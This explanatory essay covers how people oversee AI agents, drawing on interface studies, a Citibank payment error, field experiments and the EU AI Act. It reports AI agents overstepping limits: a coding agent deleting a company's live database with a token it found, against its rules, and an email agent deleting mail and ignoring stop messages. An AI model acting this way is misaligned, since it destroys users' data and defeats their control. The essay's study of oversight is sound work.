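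Asking all the questions together, right after the request, should lower c in the rule, because the manager is interrupted once instead of several times. It may also raise q, because the manager is still thinking about the request. For example, the agent could ask on Monday afternoon whether "Tuesday" means tomorrow and whether to text customers at 2 a.m. if the repair fails during the night.

The paper reports no prototype or user study of this proposal, so it can't show that early questions find more misreadings, reduce later interruptions or keep people's attention. People might answer a long list of questions at the start as carelessly as they answer a long series of prompts.

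Morae's results suggest another difficulty, which is that some questions only come up partway through a task. The version that fixed its questions at the first step made only 40.8% of the necessary pauses, and most of its pauses were wrong. This was not a test of the proposal, since that version was not designed to collect all the user's answers in advance. But on average, the right moment to pause came almost four steps into a task. For example, the question of which flavour of water the user wants comes up only after a search shows that several have the same price.

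An agent could avoid some of this difficulty by doing all the harmless research before it asks. The utility's agent could look up the repair schedule, the Northside line and the customer list without sending anything. It might find that two crews are out tonight and that the line supplies streets outside the Northside district, and ask about both when it asks about the date. It would still need to ask again if something changed during the night, such as the crew restoring power to only half of the line.

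## Which interfaces help people find and correct a misreading?

Even an agent that asks good questions will decide many details without asking, and people then have to find those choices in whatever it displays. Many agents display a long log of their steps with a summary at the end. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check such a record and then tried to design a better one. They ran three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser.

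### The price of an aquarium visit

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. They could edit its plan, watch the browser, take over from the agent, and read its log and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned to visit four times in a year.

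Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three got the right answer. The other tasks went better, with wrong results in five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers and one of nine attempts to order a pizza. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items added to the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

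The aquarium question also did not specify some details that affect the answer. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, using the average, highest or weekend price. The aquarium also charged Washington state residents different prices, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had specified something else, so their count of ten wrong answers is lenient.

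The agent's assumption about residence seems to have depended on the website's layout. The aquarium's site made visitors tick a box to claim residency, and the agent left it unticked. The Seattle Children's Museum listed all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

In the second study, participants judged answers that the agent had already produced. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand, each linked to screenshots:

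- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short text that justified the answer, with citations
- a "specification", which listed the requirements the answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
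| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each kind of summary came with its own three questions, so the questions about the specification may have been easier. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements out of 23. The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a sensible plan does not show that the agent carried out each step properly. For the aquarium, the plan would be to look up the ticket prices, multiply by four and compare the total with the cost of the passes. The agent would follow that plan whether it found the youth price or guessed it, and a flowchart with a box labelled "Look up ticket prices" would look the same either way. The flowchart therefore fails the same test as the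 bare prompt Don saw when he overwrote his report.

An assumption written out in the specification, such as "Youth ticket estimated, price not found", isn't hidden inside a box. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two summaries made the agent's work seem more reliable than it was.

People still needed some account of the agent's process. They went back to the original log eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, and some found the list confusing because it was separate from the rest of the agent's work. Seeing the process also helped reveal missing steps. One participant noticed that the agent had never read a review to see whether its writer had a child, as the question required. A badly executed step may be harder to notice this way because it can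 still appear where people expect it.

### Faster checking with the same catch rate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and an ordinary log for the rest.

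| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 4.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Average confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second and third rows are calculated from the averages in the paper, which doesn't give the counts. The catch rate was 54% with both interfaces, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false rejections. The time saved could easily be due to chance with so few people, and the rise in misplaced confidence, though large, is also uncertain.

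The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to that confidence. The ticks reflected the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. One participant accepted the result because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense to them. Another complained that a tick seemed to express complete certainty. But nobody has compared the interface with a version without ticks, so this explanation is still a guess.

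Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They could use the web, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, so ordinary users might catch fewer than 54% of such errors.

### Showing the interpretations the system didn't choose

An assumption is easier to question when the alternative is next to it. Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026), in *PLEASQLARIFY*, describe a tool that shows people several interpretations of a database question and helps them choose. It works as follows:

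1. A language model, GPT-4o, writes about 50 queries for the same question.
2. The tool runs the queries and groups those that return similar results.
3. It looks for parts of the queries that distinguish the groups, such as the column they search, and asks a yes-or-no question about the most informative one.
4. It discards the queries that don't fit the answer, then repeats the process with the rest.

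The tool chooses each question by its expected information gain:

> information gain = uncertainty before the answer − average uncertainty after it

The tool measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose the utility's agent writes 50 versions of the command to send the power-cut notice. Half use tomorrow's date and half use next week's, so asking about the date removes one bit of uncertainty. If 48 of the 50 wait for the repair and two don't, asking about that condition removes only 0.24 bits. The tool would therefore ask about the date first, even if sending the notice too early would do more damage, because it ranks questions only by how evenly they divide the possibilities. A utility would also need to weigh the harm a mistake could do, as the rule for asking does.

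In simulations, this method often settled on one interpretation within three to five questions. Chan and colleagues then gave the tool and five ambiguous questions about films to 12 people who knew some SQL. The participants completed 84% of the subtasks, counting partial solutions. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool helped more than a plain list of queries would have.

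Four participants said they hadn't realised a question was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One had read "lasting two hours" without considering whether it meant exactly two hours or longer. The manager at the utility may miss the ambiguity in "customers on the Northside line" in the same way. A manager who has always thought of the district and the line as the same thing won't look for a second list of customers unless the screen shows one.

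Seven of the 12 participants couldn't find their original interpretation for at least one question. The tool generated its queries once, at the start, and couldn't add an interpretation that the model had left out. When the researchers suggested considering other options, these participants settled on one they found satisfactory. Five participants also found an alternative they preferred to their first idea. That may be an improvement when someone is exploring a database, but a person who has to choose from a list may also give up on what they wanted, so the manager needs a way to answer "none of these".

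### Tracking earlier requests

An interface has to keep track of earlier instructions to remind the manager of last week's rule against texting customers who have medical equipment, because a list of alternatives covers only today's request. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface that does this tracking for writing tasks. A language model separate from the chat model extracts the user's goals from each message, merges them with earlier goals, and classifies the latest reply as confirming, contradicting or ignoring each one. The interface shows these results in green, red and yellow, with an explanation and highlighted passages from the reply.

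Twenty people wrote an article for two imaginary bosses with conflicting demands, such as formal language for one and conversational language for the other. Ten used OnGoal, and ten used a plain chat that listed the same six goals without verdicts on whether replies met them. People with OnGoal rated the work as less mentally demanding (2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9) and were more likely to judge that a reply met their goals. But the system's own verdicts, which it also recorded for the plain-chat group without showing them, did not improve. It judged that replies met an average of 3.7 goals with OnGoal and 3.8 without.

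Those verdicts are an imperfect measure, since users rated their accuracy at only 2.9 out of 5, but they still seem to have influenced people. Participants who could see the verdicts tended to agree with them, and felt more confident when they did. One participant changed a "no" to a "yes" after reading the system's explanation. They may have noticed something they had overlooked, or they may have dropped a correct objection, and the study doesn't show which.

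The article's goals were also matters of style, on which people can reasonably disagree. Whether a list of recipients includes customers with medical equipment is a factual question, so an ordinary program could answer it by counting those customers, without using a model.

### Turning an instruction into steps

People can also turn an instruction into a sequence of actions and then correct the sequence. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) tested this with a robot in a simulated hospital. Participants first described a task in their own words, then built a list of actions by dragging them from a menu. A program removed any step the robot could work out for itself. For example, a robot that has to deliver ibuprofen to a doctor doesn't need a separate instruction to fetch it. Participants could restore removed steps. They then indicated whether they cared about each action or only its result,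 and which steps could happen in any order.

The study recruited 61 people online. About half received a fixed goal: a patient must have ibuprofen and a doctor must have an X-ray file. Of the 28 usable lists from this group, 21 achieved both parts of the goal after the program had shortened them, five achieved one part, and two achieved neither. These numbers were the same after the participants reviewed their lists.

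This may be because the review had people judge which steps were essential, not whether the list would achieve the goal. They could also restore a step during the review, but had to go back to an earlier page to add one they had forgotten. One participant wanted to change the original steps and complained that the study had moved on too soon.

The program roughly halved the length of the lists, and the shorter lists made the robot more adaptable. When Li and Porfirio moved objects around the hospital, the robot needed 29% fewer steps with the final lists than with the originals, because it no longer went to places where the objects used to be.

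The study also shows that an agent can't tell from a word like "then" alone whether the order of steps matters. The fixed goal had no order, but 77% of the people who received it described the task with words such as "then" or "after". Some may have been describing one convenient order. Others cared about the order, including a participant who thought the patient should get medicine before any files went to staff.

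### Reviewing finished work as a diagram

The flowchart did worst in Microsoft's second study, but a different kind of diagram helped people in a later experiment. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns the record of an agent's finished work into a workflow diagram, where boxes represent operations and lines show how data passes between them. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, and run that step again.

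Twenty regular users of agents reviewed two or three finished tasks each, some with an ordinary chat and some with the workflow as well. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 7 of 23 reviews with the chat alone and 15 of 23 with the workflow. The benefit varied with the error:

| Error | Chat only | Chat and workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted an invented place name as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
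| The request swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent copied every customer review to a spreadsheet instead of only the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The workflow diagram helped most when the error changed the diagram's shape. One participant saw that results went to the first and second sheets and said, "There should be a third branch." In the task with customer reviews, the agent had read the old reviews but never used them to filter the new ones. Most people overlooked the missing connection between those steps in the diagram. The diagram would have looked the same if the invented place name had been real. The guessed youth price was a similar error, which helps explain why the flowchart helped people so little in Microsoft's study.

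People also seem to have done better when they compared different sources, for example by reading the request against the output or running a step again. Those who did this were right in 17 of 23 reviews, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. One person in the second group saw three CVs in a folder and three rows in the results, with one marked "fit", and assumed the task had worked. More careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so the comparisons may not explain the whole difference.

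Every task contained an error, so the experiment couldn't measure false rejections. A participant who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. Wu and colleagues had also refined the tool on the same tasks used in the study. But two of the errors were in the request, and participants caught them by comparing the request with a description of the intended task. The same comparison could help a manager who typed "Tuesday" but meant Wednesday.

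### Correcting a misreading

A person who has found a misreading can correct it directly, for example by choosing another date from a calendar, or can tell the system what to change. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods in a study of nine eye doctors in India. For each of 144 common questions about cataract surgery, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third gave the model instructions for changing its draft.

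The doctors rated giving instructions as the least demanding method, both mentally and physically. It saved them typing, and the model fitted new sentences into the text. But when they changed a draft, it took them an average of 85 seconds with instructions and 50 seconds with direct editing. With instructions, they had to decide what to ask for, wait, and check whether the model had done it. They gave 134 instructions to change 51 answers, and two answers needed seven instructions each.

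The researchers found five cases in which the model carried out an instruction wrongly. One doctor asked it to remove the third sentence, and it removed the second instead. Another asked it to remove everything "from eating onwards", and it deleted two sentences too many. Such misreadings of a correction can't happen when the doctor deletes the sentence directly. Direct editing, however, left nine answers with grammatical slips, wrong punctuation or informal phrasing.

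The wrong deletions seem to have done little lasting damage. The interface highlighted each change and let the doctors return to an earlier version, which the doctors said helped them catch and fix mistakes quickly. Other doctors, who did not know which method had produced each answer, rated the answers corrected through instructions about as accurate and complete as those edited directly, and slightly less likely to cause harm.

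Doctors didn't always correct the problems they noticed. One read a draft that told patients to wait a week before washing their hair in the bath. The doctor would have said two weeks, but left the draft as it was because it was "not completely wrong". People may accept a detail they wouldn't have chosen themselves when correcting it takes effort.

For the power-cut notice, correcting the date on a calendar is safer than typing a message such as "No, this Tuesday", which the agent could misread again. But a menu can't cover every correction. A manager who wants to leave out streets with a backup supply may have to describe them, and the screen should then show how the list has changed.

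It also helps if people can point to the part they want to change. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a data analysis tool that lets users drag one step of an agent's work into the chat and say what is wrong with it. The tool adds the relevant code and records to the instruction, and it flags steps that look suspicious. In a study with 15 people, those who used it finished in 17 minutes on average, 35% and 9% faster than two comparison groups. They were also more confident in their results, but given the Microsoft study, that is weak evidence that the results were better.

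People can also make corrections by editing a workflow. After each review, participants in the experiment by Wu and colleagues had to adapt the task to a slightly different purpose. They succeeded in 17 of 23 cases by editing the workflow and in 13 of 23 by writing a new request, a difference that could be due to chance. Editing the workflow took about 50 seconds longer. Nine people preferred editing the workflow, six preferred editing the earlier request, and five said it depended on the task. Those who liked the workflow found it easier to see where to make a change, and could test one step before running the rest.

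### A confirmation screen for the power cut

These findings can be combined in a screen that the manager would see before the agent sends or schedules any messages. Suppose the agent has dropped the condition, picked Tuesday of next week, taken "Northside" to mean the postal district, and forgotten the rule about medical equipment. The screen might look like this:

> **Your request:** Tell customers on the Northside line that power will be off Tuesday from 9 to 12 unless tonight's repair works.
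>
> **Message:** "Power will be off on Tuesday 10 March from 9 a.m. to noon."

| | Current setting | Change to |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for sending | None | Only if tonight's repair fails / Something else |
| Sending time | Now (Monday 2 March, 4.10 p.m.) | When the repair crew reports / Another time |
| Recipients | 4,100 customers whose postal district is Northside (show map) | 900 customers whom the Northside line supplies / Another list |
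| Date of power cut | Tuesday 10 March | Tuesday 3 March / Another date |
| Hours of power cut | 9 a.m. to noon | 9 p.m. to midnight / Other hours |
| Customers with medical equipment at home (your rule: do not text) | 0 removed from the list | Remove them |

> **Approve these settings** / **Undo last change** / **Cancel**

The manager can change any line directly. The screen then highlights the change and updates the message, the number of recipients and the other settings. The evidence for its elements varies a great deal:

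| Element | Reason for including it | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| The request beside the settings | People who compared sources caught more errors in the study by Wu and colleagues. | Partly tested. Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals when a prompt showed the request, but they added a log of earlier steps at the same time. |
| Settings that fixed rules derive from the command | A model might describe the request instead of the command. | Tested for database queries, but not for messages. |
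| A line for each detail, including those the agent filled in | People judged more wrong answers correctly with a list of requirements and assumptions. | Partly tested. Each design in that comparison had different questions. |
| "None" and "0" in place of blank lines | They make an omission visible. | Untested |
| Alternative settings | Some of the people in the study by Chan and colleagues noticed an ambiguity only when they saw alternatives. | Tried with 12 people and no comparison group |
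| "Something else" and similar options | The right interpretation may not be on the list. | Untested |
| A map of the recipients | An engineer could spot the wrong streets. | Untested |
| A count of excluded customers instead of a verdict | Users of OnGoal tended to agree with its verdicts, which they rated as not very accurate. | Untested |
| No green ticks | Ticks may have increased confidence in wrong answers. | Untested |
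| Direct changes by menu | The agent can't misread a date that the manager selects. | Tested as direct editing of text by nine doctors, but not with menus |
| Highlighted changes and an undo button | Doctors used them to recover from wrongly executed instructions. | In use in that study, but never compared with a version without them |

Nobody has tested the whole screen. Its best feature is probably that the manager can see, without technical knowledge, that "unless tonight's repair works" at the top conflicts with "None" in the first line of settings. The date and the number of recipients should also be fairly easy to check. The line about medical equipment reminds the manager of a rule they might not otherwise think of.

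The alternatives need the most care. If the agent generates them by interpreting the request several times, it may choose the postal district every time and never offer the list of 900 customers. The utility could prevent this by programming the screen to offer both lists whenever a request names a place that is also the name of a line. This would require someone who knows where the two differ, and it would cover only confusions the utility had anticipated.

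Preselecting an alternative could also matter. In the example, the agent's choices are already selected, so a manager who presses "Approve" without reading will send the wrong notice to 4,100 people. The screen could instead leave the condition and the recipients blank for the manager to fill in. This would force a decision about the two settings with the most serious consequences, but would add work to every notice, including the many the agent had read correctly. None of the studies compared these two versions.

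The screen would take longer to read than a one-line prompt. The extra time is acceptable before a mass text message but far too much for every command in a long task. The utility could reserve the full screen for messages to customers and let the agent look up repair schedules without asking.

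## How do these checks fail inside organisations?

A utility would probably not let one manager text thousands of customers without a second person's approval. The agent's draft might go into a queue, where a colleague on the communications desk approves notices for the whole region. That colleague did not write the request and may have dozens of other items to approve that day. The facts that would expose a mistake are scattered, with the repair schedule in one system, the network map in another, and last week's rule about medical equipment in the manager's own chat with the agent. If a supervisor must also approve the notice, each reviewer may check less carefully because the other is also checking.

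### Three approvals for one payment

On 11 August 2020 Citibank mistakenly sent out almost $900 million in a payment that three people had approved. No language model was involved. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent enough to repay the whole loan.

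Jesse Furman, the federal judge who tried the resulting case, explained how this happened in his February 2021 opinion. Some lenders were leaving the loan that day. The easiest way to handle this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter a repayment of the entire loan and divert the principal to a "wash account", so that it stayed inside the bank. The bank's manual told staff to set three fields to the wash account, "front", "fund" and "principal", but they set only "principal".

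Citibank required three people to agree to such a payment. A contractor in India entered it, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that the "principal" field was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but the warning didn't include the amount. Staff would have seen the same warning if they had filled in every field correctly, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

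People misread the software in this case, but the approvals failed for a reason that also applies when an agent misreads people. All three approvers checked the entry against the same wrong idea of what a correct one looked like, and a fourth from the same team might well have done the same. The procedure did not state the effect plainly, for example by showing "$894 million will leave the bank" beside the $7.8 million that staff expected. Any of the approvers could have spotted that discrepancy without knowing what the "fund" field did. Staff found the error the next morning, and the manager at first blamed a fault in Flexcube.

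The transfer didn't look like a mistake to the recipients either. Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million. According to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022), they argued that Citibank had paid exactly what Revlon owed, and that they had no reason to believe a sophisticated bank would err so badly. Furman ruled in their favour. In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that decision because the debt was not due for another three years. Citibank's staff had found the error within a day, but according to Law360's page on *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, the bank did not settle with all ten managers until December 2022, more than two years later.

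### A database deleted without a question

Nobody at PocketOS approved the command that deleted its main database, or saw it in advance. The company makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing.

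The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. It found a login credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, and a single command deleted it in nine seconds. The backups seemed to have gone too, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

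Crane says that nobody told the agent to delete anything, and that its standing rules forbade destructive commands the user hadn't explicitly requested. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that nobody requested the deletion, but describes the agent as acting on an interpretation of its task that had drifted. The agent may have taken its task to include any repair that would let it continue, in which case it both misread the task and overstepped.

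Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane treats this as a confession, but a model can write a plausible account of its mistakes that is wrong about what caused them. The message is better evidence that the agent had access to the rules than of why it broke them.

The missing check was in Railway's programming interface, which the agent used. Deletions made through it took effect immediately, without confirmation, whereas a person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Crane wants companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, for example by text message. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the interface.

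A delay works well against this kind of error. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so 48 hours would have been ample. A delay also helps even when people approve prompts without reading them, but it would help less with a silent error, which may go unnoticed for months. A confirmation prompt could have prevented the deletion, but probably only if it had mentioned the live booking records and not just "volume 3d2c42fb".

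A more limited token would have prevented the deletion without anyone checking anything. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. He wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the set-up process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Each of them had a reason to stress the other side's mistakes. Both companies confirmed that Railway later recovered the data (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

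### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway. She wrote to it from her phone four times in about three minutes, first to ask what was going on and then to tell it to stop. It carried on, and one of its commands was to remove everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. She had to run to her computer to stop it.

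Yue says her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the summary. This is plausible, because agents in the compaction experiment described earlier deleted emails in the same way. But her posts don't include the summary, so this explanation rests on her own diagnosis.

The approval requirement existed only as a sentence in the conversation. Compaction could not have removed it if the email program had refused to delete anything until Yue pressed a button. Stopping the agent also depended on the conversation, because from her phone Yue could only send it more messages.

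Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said she had grown overconfident because the same process had worked on a "toy inbox" for weeks, in a reply quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The small inbox never produced the conditions that could make the instruction disappear. An organisation could make the same mistake by trying an agent with one small team and then giving it the whole company's records.

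### Supervisors in a busy queue

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The experiment provides better evidence than famous failures of how well a check works on an ordinary day. It ran for 17 days in August 2024 and involved 647 customer service workers. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that answered standard enquiries, while they still answered less standard ones themselves. The other 345 answered all enquiries themselves.

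Workers had about three chats open at a time, so they couldn't watch the agent constantly. A monitoring program passed a chat to the worker when the problem was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also take over a chat before the program passed it to them.

With the agent, standard enquiries took about 15% less time, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned within a week with the same problem didn't clearly change. Ratings for the other enquiries rose by 0.09, apparently because workers could give those chats more attention.

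The agent had started 11,069 chats, and Wang and colleagues then matched each one to a similar chat that a worker without the agent had handled.

| Who took over from the agent | Chats | Time | Customers who returned | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, after the program found a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker, after the program detected frustration | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6.0 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
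| Worker, on their own initiative | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points, which could be chance | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

(The paper estimates times on a logarithmic scale and reads the results directly as percentages. The table converts them, so its figures differ from the paper's.)

Workers seem to have rescued the chats that the agent could not handle. They did much worse when the program called them in for a frustrated customer, which usually happened late in the conversation. They sent about nine messages in those chats, compared with ten in the others, and did less to seek information and offer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought these chats could not be saved, and conclude that people should intervene early.

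Intervening early is sensible, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much it helps. The program selected customers who had become frustrated, while the matched customers may not have been. Some of the difference in ratings would therefore have appeared even if workers had taken over promptly and done everything right. The workers may also have written less because the customers had already explained the problem to the agent.

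Pay could be another reason. For enquiries that workers handled themselves, Alibaba multiplied their pay by a quality bonus, but for standard enquiries it apparently paid only by the number of chats. A worker with three chats open would then have had a financial reason to concentrate on their own customers. The experiment didn't vary pay, so it can't show whether this mattered. Still, an organisation that pays people only for the number of items they approve shouldn't expect careful checks.

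Workers started only 19% of the takeovers, and the program started the rest. Customers for whom neither stepped in gave ratings almost a point lower than similar customers who dealt with a person. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's manner, because these customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. That seems likely, though some customers may have given up. The study didn't count misreadings, but a customer who politely accepts the answer to a question they didn't ask would trigger neither of the program's alarms.

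The agent dates from May 2024, and a current one would probably need less help. Wang and colleagues also discuss whether companies should have specialists who only supervise, which the experiment didn't test. Specialists might notice trouble sooner, but they could become less familiar with the ordinary work and would spend their days with customers whom the agent had already annoyed.

### Three places to override a price

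The Taobao workers had to decide when to take over a whole conversation. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions*, describe a system that divides a decision into parts and lets people correct each one. A city-owned tourism company uses it to price orders from travel agents for things like cable car rides and hotel rooms. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns each written pricing policy into a tree of conditions, such as the season or the size of the group. Each path through the tree ends in one price. Staff can inspect and edit the tree before anyone uses it.
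2. When an order arrives, usually as a screenshot of a chat, the model extracts the dates, the group size and the services requested.
3. An ordinary program works out how the services could be bundled and which policies could apply.
4. The model chooses the path whose conditions fit the order, and points to the words in the order that support its choice.
5. The program calculates the total.

The operator sees the result of each stage and can override it at three levels. Zhang and colleagues counted the overrides in 3,842 orders from the second half of 2025.

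| Level | What the operator changes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The path through a policy | Not reported |
| 2 | The policy | 107 of the 1,892 orders with no change at level 3 (5.7%) |
| 3 | The services in the order, or how the system bundled them | 1,950 of 3,842 orders (50.8%) |

Travel agents' coordinators often left services out or changed their plans after ordering, so the operator had to update the list. Most of the changes at level 3 therefore don't reflect misreadings. The request didn't contain the information needed for these updates, so reading the screenshot more carefully wouldn't have supplied it.

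Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of path on 2,598 items from orders that needed no change at levels 2 or 3 and whose dates and group size agreed with the records. The system's unit price matched the recorded price for 85.2% of the items. They point out that an operator can correct each of the other 14.8% with a single click, but they don't report how often operators noticed that a correction was needed.

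The records can't settle this either. If the recorded price is the one the operator approved, a wrong price that the operator overlooked would count as a match. The 14.8% would consist largely of prices that somebody had changed, and the 85.2% would include the errors that nobody caught. Developers' complaints about coding agents have the same limitation.

The paper also reports no "fatal numeric errors", but that term covers invalid units, wrong totals and prices that appear in no approved policy. It doesn't cover charging a group an approved price meant for somebody else. Some discounts depend on proof such as a military ID, which an order seldom mentions. A correctly calculated full price will look right to an operator who doesn't know that the travellers have such proof.

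The design still has a clear advantage over a single "approve" button, because the operator can see which policy and which condition produced a price, and can change one without affecting the rest. It has also cut the time per order from about ten minutes to under two, and the company has reduced its order team from 15–20 people to three. It is unknown whether those three people catch as many errors as the larger team did.

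### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current official text of that duty, the provider of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable those people to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
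- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

An agent that tidies a personal inbox is not a high-risk system, but Yue's unanswered messages show why the last item is there. Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate checks protect against one person relying on the other, but they would not have helped Citibank, where all the approvers shared the same mistaken belief.

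The duties don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education and criminal proceedings. They start on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which concerns products that already have their own safety rules. Annex III also includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so an agent that switched power lines on and off might count as high-risk, but one that only texts customers probably wouldn't.

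Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act places the duty about automation bias on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider must make it possible for people to be aware of the bias, but the bias arises at the organisation that uses the system. That organisation decides how many cases each person handles, how much training they get and whether anyone holds them accountable for mistakes. The Act requires it to choose competent people for the job, but doesn't extend the duty about automation bias to it.

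Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a duty to give notice. A line at the bottom of the screen warning that "people tend to over-rely on AI" might then be enough to meet it. Such a notice would probably achieve little, since developers who had heard of accidents with agents were no more careful about approving actions than those who hadn't. If a provider goes further and makes its system sound doubtful about everything, people may start to reject correct results, which would harm the organisation and the people affected by its decisions.

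American law has a rule about who bears the loss when nobody had a chance to correct a mistake. It comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, and it applies to people who deal with an "electronic agent". The term is much older than agents built on language models and covers any program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Suppose a customer of the utility wants a one-year contract and types "3 years" to the company's agent by mistake. If the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, the customer can escape the contract, provided they tell the company promptly once they learn of the error, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and have not benefited from it.

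The rule gives companies a reason to show customers what they are about to agree to. But it covers only an individual's own error when dealing with someone else's agent. It wouldn't help the utility manager, whose own agent misread a request, and it doesn't clearly cover a customer who typed the right thing but was misunderstood by the company's agent. Other law, such as the law of mistake, may apply in those cases. The rule also stops protecting customers once the agent gives them a real chance to correct the error, so a confirmation screen can shift the loss from the company to a customer who clicked "Yes" without reading it.

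### Does a duty to oversee just move the blame?

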